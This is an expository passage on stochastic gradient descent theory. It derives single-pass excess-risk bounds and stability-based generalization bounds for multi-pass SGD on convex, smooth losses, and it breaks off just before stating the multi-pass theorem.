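# Uniform Stability and Generalization of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent, Compared with Single-Pass Guarantees

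## Stochastic gradient descent, passes over the data, and uniform stability defined

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for fitting machine-learning models to data. A model, for this purpose, is a vector w of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A loss function f(w; z) scores how badly the model with parameters w does on a single example z. If the model predicts house prices, then z is one house with its sale price, and f might be the squared difference between prediction and price. The gradient ∇f(w; z) points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so SGD moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, one example after another:

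wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇f(wₜ; z)

Here z is the example used at step t, and η is the step size. The method goes back to a 1951 paper by Robbins and Monro. Practitioners often average the gradient over a small batch of examples instead of using just one. Theorists often move w back to the nearest point of a bounded region whenever a step leaves it (projection), and return an average of the last several parameter vectors instead of the final one. Where the loss has a kink, and so no gradient, they use a subgradient, which is the slope of any line that touches the graph at that point and never rises above it.

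### Passes and the order of the examples

The training set S contains n examples z₁, …, zₙ, assumed to be independent draws from one unknown distribution. In one pass, or epoch, SGD uses each example once. Single-pass SGD uses no example more than once. Multi-pass SGD makes K passes, which take T = Kn steps. For example, 3 passes over 10,000 examples take 30,000 steps.

Running SGD for more than one pass requires choosing the order of the examples. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, define the usual options. Single-shuffle SGD puts the training set in one random order and repeats that order in every pass. Multi-shuffle SGD picks a new random order for each pass. With-replacement SGD isn't organized into passes and draws each example at random from all n, including those already drawn.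 Names vary across papers. For instance, *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization* (2026) calls multi-shuffle "random reshuffling" and adds an "incremental gradient" variant that repeats a fixed, nonrandom order.

Shuffling visits every example once per pass, whereas 10,000 random draws with replacement from 10,000 examples miss about 37% of them and pick some three or four times. So a "pass" of with-replacement SGD just means n steps. People who train deep networks mostly shuffle, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026). Theorists like with-replacement sampling because its draws are independent, which makes the mathematics much easier.

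During the first pass, the order of the examples makes no difference on average. They are independent draws, so shuffling them leaves their distribution unchanged, as Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. From the second pass on, every example SGD uses has already influenced w.

### Two risks and the gap between them

What matters in the end is how the model does on new data. The population risk F(w) is the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. Nobody can compute it, since nobody knows the distribution. The empirical risk is the average loss on the training set, which anyone can compute:

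F_S(w) = (1/n) [f(w; z₁) + … + f(w; zₙ)]

Write A for a training procedure, such as SGD with a particular step size and number of passes, and A(S) for the model it returns when run on S. The generalization gap is F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S)), population risk minus empirical risk. (Some papers flip the sign or take the absolute value, which is worth checking before comparing their formulas.)

A small gap alone is not much of an achievement. A procedure that returns the same model whatever the data has an expected gap of zero and learns nothing. The better yardstick is the excess risk, F(A(S)) − F(w⋆), where w⋆ is the model with the lowest population risk. To get at it, let w_S be the model with the lowest empirical risk, then add and subtract two terms:

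F(A(S)) − F(w⋆) = [F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))] + [F_S(A(S)) − F_S(w_S)] + [F_S(w_S) − F(w⋆)]

The opening bracket is the generalization gap. The middle one is the optimization error, meaning how far training stopped short of the best possible fit to S. The last bracket, F_S(w_S) − F(w⋆), is at most zero in expectation, for a simple reason. Since w_S has the lowest empirical risk of all models, F_S(w_S) ≤ F_S(w⋆) on every data set. And w⋆ depends only on the distribution, never on which examples happened to land in S, so its average loss on S is an honest estimate of its population risk: the expected value of F_S(w⋆) is exactly F(w⋆). Hence

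expected excess risk ≤ expected generalization gap + expected optimization error.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) give the split in this form in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026) measure the optimization error against w⋆ instead of w_S in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, which turns the inequality into an equality.

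The honest-estimate argument works for w⋆ but fails for A(S), because A(S) does depend on S. That dependence is the entire difficulty.

Every term can be computed by hand in a simple case. Suppose each example z is a number, the model is a single number w, and the loss is (w − z)². The best model w⋆ is the mean of the distribution, and its population risk is the variance, σ². The best fit to the training set is the sample average. With step size 1/(2t) at step t, w is the running average of the examples so far, so SGD reaches the sample average exactly after one pass and the optimization error is zero. The sample average has expected empirical risk σ²(1 − 1/n) and expected population risk σ²(1 + 1/n). The gap is therefore 2σ²/n, the remaining bracket is −σ²/n, and the excess risk is their sum, σ²/n. The inequality gives 2σ²/n, twice the actual excess risk.

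A model can fit its training set badly and still do well on new data if its generalization gap is negative by about the same amount as its optimization error. Koren and colleagues constructed convex problems in which this happens to single-pass SGD. A small upper bound on the sum of the gap and the optimization error proves that a model is good, but a large value for either one does not prove that it is bad.

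### Convex, Lipschitz, smooth

Four conditions on the shape of the loss appear often in theorems about SGD. In the definitions below, u and v are any two parameter vectors and ‖u − v‖ is the distance between them.

A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. A convex function has no false bottoms: every local minimum is a global one. It is γ-strongly convex if it also curves upward at least as fast as a parabola:

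f(u) ≥ f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩ + (γ/2) ‖u − v‖²

where the angle brackets denote the inner product.

A loss is L-Lipschitz if |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L ‖u − v‖. Its gradients then have length at most L, so one step of SGD moves the parameters by at most ηL. A loss is β-smooth if ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ β ‖u − v‖, which limits how fast its gradient can change.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, work through simple one-dimensional examples, all of them convex:

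| Loss | Strongly convex? | Lipschitz? | Smooth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, x² | Yes, γ = 2 | Only on a bounded interval (L = 2r for x between −r and r) | Yes, β = 2 |
| Absolute loss, the distance of x from 0 | No | Yes, L = 1 | No: the slope jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0 |
| Logistic loss, log(1 + eˣ) | No | Yes, L = 1 | Yes, β = 1/4 |

The slope of the squared loss changes gradually but can grow without limit, while the slope of the absolute loss is bounded but jumps at one point. With several parameters, the squared loss in the top row is no longer strongly convex on a single example, because changing w at right angles to that example's inputs doesn't change the prediction, and so doesn't change the loss.

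Smoothness matters for stability because it affects whether a gradient step moves two nearby models further apart. With loss w², an SGD step of size η multiplies w by 1 − 2η, so for any η up to 1, two values of w updated on the same example end no further apart than they began. Such an update is called nonexpansive. The absolute loss |w| is not smooth, and its update can move two values apart. With η = 0.01, a step sends 0.001 and −0.001 to −0.009 and 0.009, nine times as far apart. The loss for a neural network is usually not convex, so the argument needs other tools there.

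### Uniform stability and the swapping argument

Back to the gap. Suppose someone replaces one of the n training examples with another and trains again. If the new model is always nearly the same as the old one, then no single example can have left much of a mark on it, and one would expect the model to do about as well on new examples as on its own training data. Uniform stability turns that intuition into a number. In the version that Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, applied to SGD, a procedure A is ε-uniformly stable if, for all data sets S and S′ that differ in at most one example, and for every example z,

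E[f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε

The expectation covers only the procedure's own randomness, such as the shuffling. The definition takes the worst case over the data set, the replacement and the test example.

To prove that a stable procedure has a small expected generalization gap, let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be the training set, and let z′₁, …, z′ₙ be n more examples drawn independently from the same distribution. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ replaced by z′ᵢ.

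1. The model A(S) has never been near z′ᵢ, so its expected loss on z′ᵢ is its expected population risk: E[F(A(S))] = E[f(A(S); z′ᵢ)].
2. The examples zᵢ and z′ᵢ are independent draws from the same distribution, so exchanging their names changes no expected value. Therefore E[f(A(S); zᵢ)] = E[f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ)]. Both sides are the expected loss of a model on an example from its own training set.
3. Average over all i and subtract. The expected gap, E[F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))], equals the average over i of E[f(A(S); z′ᵢ) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ)].

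Since S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ differ in one example, each term in that average is at most ε, and so is the expected gap. Swapping the two data sets shows that the expected gap is also at least −ε.

The identity in step 3 is exact and holds for any procedure, stable or not. The expected gap equals the average effect of one swap on the loss at the swapped example. Uniform stability is a stronger condition, and the bound it gives on the gap is looser. In the averaging example above, suppose every z lies between −1 and 1. One swap moves the sample average by at most 2/n, which changes the loss on any example by at most 8/n. For n = 10,000, that gives ε = 0.0008. The true expected gap is at most 2/n, or 0.0002, and it equals 2/n when z is −1 or 1 with equal probability.

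The proof requires the n examples to be independent of one another, but it does not require the example at step t to be new to the model, so it holds for any number of passes. Vansover-Hager and colleagues identify this as the crucial advantage of stability for multi-pass SGD. The proof does not establish how large ε is for a given procedure. For SGD, ε depends on the step size, the number of steps and the shape of the loss.

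Because the parameters are often easier to track than the loss, uniform argument stability (or argument stability) instead bounds the expected distance between A(S) and A(S′). If that distance is at most δ and the loss is L-Lipschitz, the procedure is Lδ-uniformly stable. Both kinds of stability are properties of the training procedure, not of the set of models it chooses from. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) stresses this distinction.

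Uniform stability came out of work on how far to trust the error estimate from leaving out each training example in turn. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, bounded the error of that estimate for nearest-neighbour-style classifiers. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, related this error to the probability that deleting one example changes the classifier's decision. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, then defined uniform stability, at first for removing an example instead of replacing one. A stability bound for removal implies one for replacement that is at most twice as large.

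### One pass or several

To illustrate the size of these bounds, let n = 10,000, so that 1/√n = 0.01. Let L = 1, so that no gradient has norm greater than 1, and let D = 1, where D is the distance from the starting point to the best model w⋆. The untrained starting model then has an excess risk of at most LD = 1. If projection also keeps the parameters within distance 1 of w⋆, every model that SGD returns has an excess risk of at most 1. A bound of 1 or more on the excess risk is then vacuous, while a bound of 0.01 is useful.

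For convex losses, classical theory guarantees excess risk of order 0.01 after a single pass over 10,000 examples with a well-chosen step size. If SGD continues through the same examples for 20,000 or 100,000 steps, the empirical risk will usually keep falling, but the classical argument no longer applies because it needs new examples. In 2025, Vansover-Hager and colleagues still described it as an unanswered question how much the population risk suffers, if at all, when SGD tuned for one pass makes a few more.

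## Proofs for a single pass, in which every example is new

The classical guarantee for a single pass began with the problem of finding the level x in an experiment, such as the dose of a drug, at which the average response M(x) equals a target α. Each observed response is noisy, and M rises with x in some unknown way. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, proposed measuring the response y at the current level and then moving the level by a(α − y), where the step a shrinks roughly like 1/n after n measurements. If M is the slope of a population risk and α is zero, this is SGD with one parameter, and assuming that M rises with x means assuming that the risk is convex.

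One of their applications was finding the dose at which a given fraction of subjects respond, when the experimenter sees only whether each subject responded. When that fraction is one half, the procedure is SGD on a scaled absolute loss, equal to half the distance between the dose and the subject's hidden threshold.

Robbins and Monro proved that the expected squared distance between the current level and the right one goes to zero. They gave no rate and did not claim that the procedure was efficient.

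The first convergence rates were for smooth, strongly convex risks. Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, trace the early analysis to Chung (1954) and Sacks (1958). For these risks, step sizes proportional to 1/t give an excess risk of order 1/t after t steps, but the step sizes have to suit the curvature. For example, when minimizing x²/10 from x = 1 without noise, step sizes of 5/t reach the minimum on the first step, while step sizes of 1/t leave x above 0.012 after a billion steps.

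Nemirovski and Yudin (1978), in *Cesari convergence of the gradient method of approximating saddle points*, had already avoided this problem by taking longer steps and returning an average of the models visited along the way. Longer steps make the path noisier, but averaging removes much of the noise. Their 1983 book, *Problem Complexity and Method Efficiency in Optimization*, worked out the theory and proved a matching lower bound.

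David Ruppert in 1988 and Boris Polyak in 1990 independently proposed averaging for a different class of problems. Nemirovski and Rubinstein (2002) point out in *An Efficient Stochastic Approximation Algorithm for Stochastic Saddle Point Problems* that Polyak's version was originally for smooth, strongly convex objectives. For these objectives, averaging achieves the 1/t rate without step sizes matched so exactly to the curvature.

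### The derivation

Let w₁ be the starting model, zₜ the example at step t, and gₜ = ∇f(wₜ; zₜ) the gradient. SGD takes T ≤ n steps and uses no example twice. The population risk F is convex, every gradient has norm at most L, and the starting distance ‖w₁ − w⋆‖ is D.

1. Expand the squared distance to the best model after one step:

   ‖wₜ₊₁ − w⋆‖² = ‖wₜ − w⋆‖² − 2η ⟨gₜ, wₜ − w⋆⟩ + η² ‖gₜ‖²

   If SGD projects back onto a convex region that contains w⋆, the left side can only get smaller, and the equality becomes "at most".

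2. Take the expectation given the past, meaning given z₁, …, zₜ₋₁. Those examples determine wₜ completely, and zₜ is independent of them. Averaging the gradient over a new draw therefore gives the gradient of the population risk:

   **E[gₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁] = ∇F(wₜ)**

   This is the only line that needs a new example.

3. Use convexity. The graph of F lies above its tangent at wₜ, so ⟨∇F(wₜ), wₜ − w⋆⟩ ≥ F(wₜ) − F(w⋆). Put this into step 1, along with ‖gₜ‖ ≤ L, and rearrange:

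   2η E[F(wₜ) − F(w⋆)] ≤ E‖wₜ − w⋆‖² − E‖wₜ₊₁ − w⋆‖² + η²L²

4. Add up these inequalities for t = 1, …, T. Each squared distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except the first, which is D², and the last, which is not negative and can be dropped. Dividing by 2ηT leaves

   average over t of E[F(wₜ) − F(w⋆)] ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2

5. Return the average model w̄ = (w₁ + … + w_T)/T. Since F is convex, F(w̄) is at most the average of the F(wₜ), so the same bound holds for w̄:

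   E[F(w̄)] − F(w⋆) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2

Robbins and Monro already had steps 1 and 2 in 1951, for a single parameter. They lacked the combination of convexity, the telescoping sum and the average, which gives a numerical error bound rather than only a proof of eventual convergence.

The first term on the right is the cost of starting far away, and it shrinks as the steps get longer or more numerous. The second is the cost of noise and overshooting, and it grows with the step size. The two balance at η = D/(L√T), where each equals DL/(2√T). One full pass has T = n, so

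**E[F(w̄)] − F(w⋆) ≤ DL/√n**

With n = 10,000 and D = L = 1, the best step size is 0.01 and the bound is 0.01.

A poorly chosen step size raises the bound only mildly. A step ten times too long (0.1) or too short (0.001) raises it to 0.0505. This is why Nemirovski and colleagues call the method robust. They also show that steps proportional to 1/√t achieve a bound of the same order even when T is not fixed in advance, provided the average covers a fixed fraction of the run, such as its second half.

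The proof makes few assumptions. The losses need not be smooth, so it covers the absolute loss, with subgradients in place of gradients. The individual losses need not be convex either, as long as their average F is. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. The proof bounds the excess population risk directly, without using the empirical risk F_S or splitting the excess risk into a generalization gap and an optimization error. As Vansover-Hager and colleagues stress, the generalization gap therefore cannot explain why a single pass works.

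### The same proof as a statement about regret

The algebra can be arranged differently, and the second arrangement shows more clearly what role randomness plays. Suppose that each individual loss is convex, and record the loss on every example just before SGD trains on it. The regret is the total of those losses minus the total loss of w⋆ on the same examples:

regret = [f(w₁; z₁) + … + f(w_T; z_T)] − [f(w⋆; z₁) + … + f(w⋆; z_T)]

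Convexity of each loss gives f(wₜ; zₜ) − f(w⋆; zₜ) ≤ ⟨gₜ, wₜ − w⋆⟩. Step 1 and the telescoping sum then give

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηL²T/2

The argument so far uses no probability, so the bound holds for any sequence of examples, even one that an adversary picked to make SGD perform badly. Martin Zinkevich proved a bound of this type in 2003 for gradient descent on an arbitrary stream of convex losses.

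Probability is needed to turn the regret into a statement about new data. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Alex Conconi and Claudio Gentile made this conversion, now called online-to-batch, in 2004. Since wₜ does not depend on zₜ, the expected value of f(wₜ; zₜ) is the expected population risk of wₜ. The expected value of f(w⋆; zₜ) is F(w⋆), as before. So the expected regret divided by T is the average expected excess risk of the models produced during the pass. In the running example, the regret is at most 50 + 50 = 100 over 10,000 examples, so this average is at most 0.01.

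During the first pass, the running average of f(wₜ; zₜ) is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average population risk of w₁, …, w_T. Recording it takes almost no extra computation and requires no separate test set.

### Why no algorithm does much better

A coin-flipping problem shows that the order DL/√n cannot be improved. Each example z is +1 or −1, the model is a number w between −1 and 1, and the loss is −zw. One side of the coin has probability 0.505, but the learner doesn't know which, so the average value of z is either 0.01 or −0.01. The best model is w = 1 in the first case and w = −1 in the second. If the learner picks the opposite value, its expected loss is 0.02 higher.

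In 10,000 flips, the favoured side comes up 5,050 times on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so it fails to get a majority about 16% of the time. Choosing the majority side therefore has an expected excess risk of about 0.16 × 0.02 = 0.0032, and no rule can do better for both possible coins. Here D = 1 (starting from w = 0) and L = 1, so the guarantee for SGD is 0.01, about three times the smallest value any algorithm could achieve.

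Nemirovski and Yudin proved the general theorem, and *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization* (Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues, 2010) gave a sharper version. In this setting, an algorithm picks any T points, one at a time, and receives a noisy value and a noisy gradient of the risk at each. Once T is large enough, every algorithm has an error of at least order L/√T on some convex L-Lipschitz problem over a ball of radius 1. On the cube [−1, 1]^d, the order becomes L√(d/T). This agrees with the formula for SGD, because the corners of the cube are at distance √d from its centre.

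This makes SGD minimax optimal, meaning that no method improves on it by more than a constant factor on the hardest problem in the class. The lower bound in the coin example comes from the information in 10,000 flips, and going through the same flips ten times yields the same count. Extra passes therefore cannot improve the worst-case order on the full class of convex Lipschitz problems. They can only help on a narrower class of problems or make up for a first pass that used a poor step size.

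Narrower classes of problems allow faster rates. Duchi's *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Optimization* gives upper and lower bounds for γ-strongly convex risks as exercises. With steps of 1/(γt), the average excess risk over T steps is at most M²(log T + 1)/(2γT), where M² bounds the expected squared length of a gradient. No method that uses T noisy gradients with noise variance σ² can guarantee an excess risk below σ²/(32γT). Strong convexity therefore improves the rate from 1/√T to roughly 1/T, but the upper bound grows as γ shrinks. With M = 1, γ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, it is about 0.05, five times the general bound.

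### The last model instead of the average

The derivation bounds the average risk of the models produced during the run, so it doesn't ensure that the final model, or last iterate, is good, even though that is the model people usually keep. Averaging over fewer steps weakens the bound. In the running example, where projection keeps every model within distance 1 of w⋆, averaging over only the last 5,000 steps gives a bound of 0.015, and averaging over the last 100 gives 0.505. For the final step alone, the bound is about 50, which is vacuous.

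Better proofs recover most of the guarantee, and work from 2026 settled how much. Ohad Shamir and Tong Zhang showed in 2013 that with steps proportional to 1/√t the last iterate has an excess risk of order log T/√T. Nicholas Harvey and colleagues proved in 2019 that the log T factor is unavoidable for those steps. The same year, Prateek Jain and colleagues designed a step-size schedule that removes the factor but depends on T, and they conjectured that no schedule could remove it without knowing T.

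Kornowski and Shamir (2026) proved the conjecture in *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal*. If the step sizes don't depend on when training stops, the best possible guarantee for the last iterate is of order √(log T/T). The lower bound holds even without noise in the gradients.

The proof uses two constraints on the step sizes. First, SGD may stop right after a long step. If it is at the minimum of |w| and takes a subgradient step of size η, it ends up η away. The steps must therefore be small, of order 1/√t up to logarithms, whenever training might stop. Second, SGD never reaches the minimum if its steps are too small, so their sum must reach order √t. Together, these constraints mean that the step size must be roughly 1/√t most of the time, and a more robust version of the construction by Harvey and colleagues then applies.

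For a region of diameter 1, L = 1 and 10,000 steps, the 2013 guarantee for the last iterate is 0.22 and the one by Kornowski and Shamir is 0.096, compared with 0.01 for the average. Some of that difference comes from loose constants, since √(log T) is only about 3. The extra logarithmic factor comes from requiring a guarantee that holds whenever training stops. In one pass over a data set of known size, T = n is known before training starts, so a schedule like Jain's avoids the factor.

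Guarantees for how a single run behaves forever can be weaker than guarantees for the average over runs at a given step. In *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD*, Ou, Paudice and Wang (2026) proved single-run guarantees assuming only that the squared length of the gradient is finite on average. The last iterate's excess risk after k steps shrinks like k^(−1/4) for non-smooth convex losses, and like k^(−1/3) for smooth losses if the gradient of the risk vanishes at the best model. Both rates are optimal up to logarithms. Suitable averages of the iterates get close to k^(−1/2), because averaging dampens the rare, large noise that arrives late in training. Under this section's stronger assumption, that no gradient is longer than L, earlier high-probability bounds already give nearly k^(−1/2) for the last iterate too.

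Two other papers relax the assumptions about noise. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Unbounded Problems* (2026) doesn't require a uniform bound on the variance of the gradient noise, and still reaches a rate of 1/√T when T is known and ln T/√T when it isn't. *On the Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped Gradient Methods* (2026) covers heavy-tailed noise, using SGD that shortens any gradient longer than a threshold. The last iterate of this method matches the best known high-probability rate for the average of the iterates.

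Smooth losses with little noise are the most favourable case. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) proves that when a single model minimizes the loss on every example, the last iterate's excess risk falls like 1/T up to logarithms for any constant step size below 2/β. The best earlier rate at step size 1/β was 1/√T. At that step size, the new bound is 1056 βD² log³(eT)/T. With β = D = 1, this is about 112 at 10,000 steps and takes more than ten million steps to drop below 0.5, a level that smoothness already guarantees for the untrained model. The theorem therefore settles the rate up to logarithms but is no use for predicting the risk of a particular run of ordinary length.

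### What breaks at step n + 1

As Hardt and colleagues noted, the classical bounds hold only for a single pass, because the bold line in step 2 fails when SGD reuses an example. Suppose SGD picks an old example, say z₁, at step n + 1. The current model wₙ₊₁ depends on z₁, and both are fixed given the past. The gradient ∇f(wₙ₊₁; z₁) is therefore a fixed vector, which need not equal ∇F(wₙ₊₁), even on average.

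The mean-estimation example, with loss (w − z)², shows exactly how the proof fails when SGD reuses an example. After one pass with the step sizes given earlier, the model is the sample average. The proof needs the expected value of g·(w − w⋆) to match that of F′(w)·(w − w⋆), which is 2σ²/n, and with a new example it does. If SGD reuses z₁ instead, the expected value is zero, because z₁ has already pulled the sample average towards itself and this correlation cancels the useful part of the gradient. The step then makes no expected progress towards w⋆, while the η²‖g‖² term still adds to the squared distance. The damage in this problem is slight for small η. A later section constructs problems that show how bad it can get.

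The guarantee weakens gradually as examples are reused. In the running example no model has an excess risk above 1, so each step on a reused example adds at most 1 to the sum in step 4, which is at most 100 after one pass. After 100 more steps on old examples, the sum is at most 200, so the average of all 10,100 models has an excess risk of at most 200/10,100, or about 0.02. After a complete second pass, the bound is 10,100/20,000, or about 0.5, which is nearly useless. Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove lower bounds that start at the end of the second pass, but leave open how quickly overfitting sets in during it.

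Part of the proof holds for any number of passes. For a fixed S, the expected gradient at every step of with-replacement SGD is ∇F_S(wₜ), the gradient of the empirical risk, so the derivation still holds with F_S in place of F. At η = 0.01 and T = 100,000 steps, the average model's expected empirical risk is at most 0.0055 above that of w⋆. Shuffled passes need an extra argument, because the examples left in a pass depend on those already used. Dheeraj Nagaraj and colleagues supplied one for smooth losses in 2019, and Koren and colleagues extended it to non-smooth losses.

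The regret bound also still holds, since it applies to any sequence, including one with repeats. Only the conversion from regret to population risk fails, because from the second pass on, f(wₜ; zₜ) is the loss on an example the model has already trained on, and a low value may only reflect memorization. Hardt and colleagues therefore kept the classical argument for the empirical risk, where it still works, and used uniform stability to get from there to the population risk.

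## Stability proofs for repeated passes when the loss is convex and smooth

Hardt and colleagues bound the influence of a single training example by comparing two runs of SGD. One run trains on S and the other on S′, which differs from S in one example. Both runs start from the same parameters w₁ and use the same random sequence of example indices. Let δₜ = ‖wₜ − w′ₜ‖ be the distance between the two models just before step t. This distance is zero until the runs first use the example in which S and S′ differ, and the proof limits how fast it can grow after that.

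Sharing the random choices does not weaken the result, because uniform stability compares the expected losses of the two runs, and neither expectation depends on whether the choices are shared. The theorem assumes that the loss on every example is convex, β-smooth and L-Lipschitz.

### Steps on a shared example add no distance

Most steps use an example that S and S′ have in common. The two runs then apply the same update, G(w) = w − η∇f(w), to two different models. The expansion lemma states that for a convex, β-smooth loss and any step size η ≤ 2/β, this update is nonexpansive:

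‖G(u) − G(v)‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖

For the loss w², simple arithmetic was enough, because its curvature is the same everywhere. Other losses curve by different amounts in different places, and for them the proof uses an inequality called co-coercivity:

⟨∇f(u) − ∇f(v), u − v⟩ ≥ (1/β) ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖²

Convexity alone makes the left side nonnegative. Smoothness supplies the rest. Take the function φ(w) = f(w) − ⟨∇f(v), w⟩. It is still convex and β-smooth, and its gradient is zero at v, so v is its minimum. From any point, a gradient step of size 1/β lowers a β-smooth function by at least the squared length of its gradient divided by 2β. Starting at u, this gives

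φ(v) ≤ φ(u) − ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖²/(2β)

Writing the same inequality with u and v exchanged and adding the two gives co-coercivity.

Now expand the squared distance after one step and use co-coercivity on the middle term:

‖G(u) − G(v)‖² = ‖u − v‖² − 2η ⟨∇f(u) − ∇f(v), u − v⟩ + η² ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖²

≤ ‖u − v‖² − η(2/β − η) ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖²

The subtracted term is not negative when η ≤ 2/β, which proves the lemma. In the running example, η = 0.01 satisfies this condition for any β up to 200. Projecting both models back onto a convex region doesn't increase the distance between them either.

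The lemma does not cover some popular variants of SGD. Hardt and colleagues suggested clipping long gradients as a simple way to enforce a bound L, but an ICML reviewer of the paper questioned whether the expansion bounds still hold with clipping. They can fail when there is more than one parameter. For example, the loss (x² + 100y²)/2 has β = 100, so the lemma allows step sizes up to 0.02. An ordinary step with step size 0.02 reduces the distance between the points (2, 0.2) and (1, 0) from 1.020 to 1.000. If SGD clips gradients to length 1, a step with the same step size increases the distance to 1.034.

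### How far apart the two runs can drift

The distance between the two runs can grow only when they use the differing example, and then by at most 2ηL, because each run moves by at most ηL in a single step. Hardt and colleagues call the full argument the growth recursion.

1. If step t uses a shared example, then δₜ₊₁ ≤ δₜ, by the expansion lemma.
2. If step t uses the differing example, then δₜ₊₁ ≤ δₜ + 2ηₜL, by the triangle inequality.
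3. With-replacement SGD picks the differing example with probability 1/n, whatever happened before. Hence E[δₜ₊₁] ≤ E[δₜ] + 2ηₜL/n.
4. Adding up over T steps, the expected final distance is at most (2L/n)(η₁ + … + η_T).
5. The loss is L-Lipschitz, so its value on any example z differs between the two models by at most L times their distance.

This gives the theorem:

**ε ≤ (2L²/n) Σηₜ**

With a constant step size, the right side is 2L²ηT/n, or 2L²ηK for K passes. In the running example (n = 10,000, L = 1, η = 0.01), SGD samples the differing example once per pass on average, and each time adds at most 0.02 to the distance. The bound on the generalization gap is therefore 0.02 after one pass and 0.2 after ten, and it becomes vacuous after fifty, when it reaches 1.

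In this proof, reusing examples only adds encounters with the differing example. The sample size n enters only through the probability of an encounter, and it cancels out of the final bound, 2L²ηK. Doubling the data set therefore doesn't improve the bound if the step size and number of passes stay the same. More data helps only because it makes a smaller η worthwhile. For a single pass, the classical choice is η = D/(L√n), which makes the bound 2DL/√n.

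When η is constant, the stability bound for shuffled SGD holds for every possible shuffle, not just in expectation. Each pass uses the differing example exactly once, and that step adds at most 2ηL to the distance between the two runs. At every other step, both runs process the same example, so the distance cannot grow. After K passes, the distance is therefore at most 2ηLK, whether the data are shuffled once or before every pass. If η changes during a pass, the bound depends on where in the pass the differing example falls. A random shuffle puts it at each position with equal probability, so the expected distance is again at most (2L/n)Σηₜ.

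The title *Train faster, generalize better* refers to the sum of step sizes, Σηₜ. A run can keep this sum small by taking few steps or many tiny ones. Neither guarantees low excess risk, and another ICML reviewer asked Hardt and colleagues to make that clear early in the paper.

### Averaging and strong convexity

The single-pass guarantee is for the average of all the models in the run, and the stability of that average is twice as good. The distance between two averages is at most the average of the distances δ₁, …, δ_T. With constant η, the expected value of δₜ is at most 2ηL(t − 1)/n, which grows steadily from zero, so its average over the run is about half its final value. The average model therefore satisfies

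ε ≤ ηL²T/n

An encounter late in training has moved only the last few models, and these make up a small share of the average.

Strong convexity does more, because it pulls the two runs back together at every step. Suppose that the loss on every example is γ-strongly convex and η ≤ 1/β. Then f(w) equals φ(w) + (γ/2)‖w‖² for some φ that is convex and (β − γ)-smooth, and one gradient step on f is

G(w) = (1 − ηγ) [w − (η/(1 − ηγ)) ∇φ(w)]

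The bracket is a gradient step on φ, short enough for the expansion lemma, so G multiplies every distance by at most 1 − ηγ. (The corresponding lemma in the paper, as printed, gives only 1 − ηγ/2, which would double the final bound.) The recursion becomes

E[δₜ₊₁] ≤ (1 − ηγ) E[δₜ] + 2ηL/n

At a distance of 2L/(γn), the shrinkage in one step exactly offsets the expected push from the differing example. A distance that starts at zero never exceeds this level, so

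**ε ≤ 2L²/(γn)**

for any number of steps. With γ = 0.01 and the running example's other values, the recursion gives 0.0126 after one pass and 0.02 after ten, compared with 0.02 and 0.2 without strong convexity. Hardt and colleagues also treat the step sizes 1/(γt) that give the fastest rates for a single pass. The bound is then (2L² + βρ)/(γn), where ρ is the largest possible loss. The extra term pays for the early steps, which are too long for the lemma.

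The theorem requires SGD to project onto a bounded region, because the gradients of a strongly convex loss grow without limit. L is the length of the longest gradient within that region. The loss on a single example is rarely strongly convex by itself, so the strong convexity usually comes from adding a penalty (μ/2)‖w‖², which shifts the best model towards zero.

That shift adds to the excess risk, by an amount that is easy to bound when training starts from w = 0. The penalty at the best model w⋆ is μD²/2. If SGD runs until it has minimized the penalized empirical risk, the excess risk is at most μD²/2 + 2L²/(μn), where L refers to the loss without its penalty. Setting μ = 2L/(D√n) makes the two terms equal, and their sum is 2DL/√n, or 0.02 in the running example. With a suitable penalty, the bound therefore stays at twice the single-pass guarantee, however many passes SGD makes.

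### From stability to excess risk

Without a penalty, the optimization error has to come from somewhere else. The classical derivation still works for the empirical risk under with-replacement sampling, as the single-pass proof already showed. Adding its bound to the stability of the average model gives

D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 + ηL²T/n

The first two terms are the optimization error and the last is the stability. Their sum is smallest at

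η = (D/L) √(n/(T(n + 2T)))

which yields the multi-pass theorem of Hardt and colleagues:

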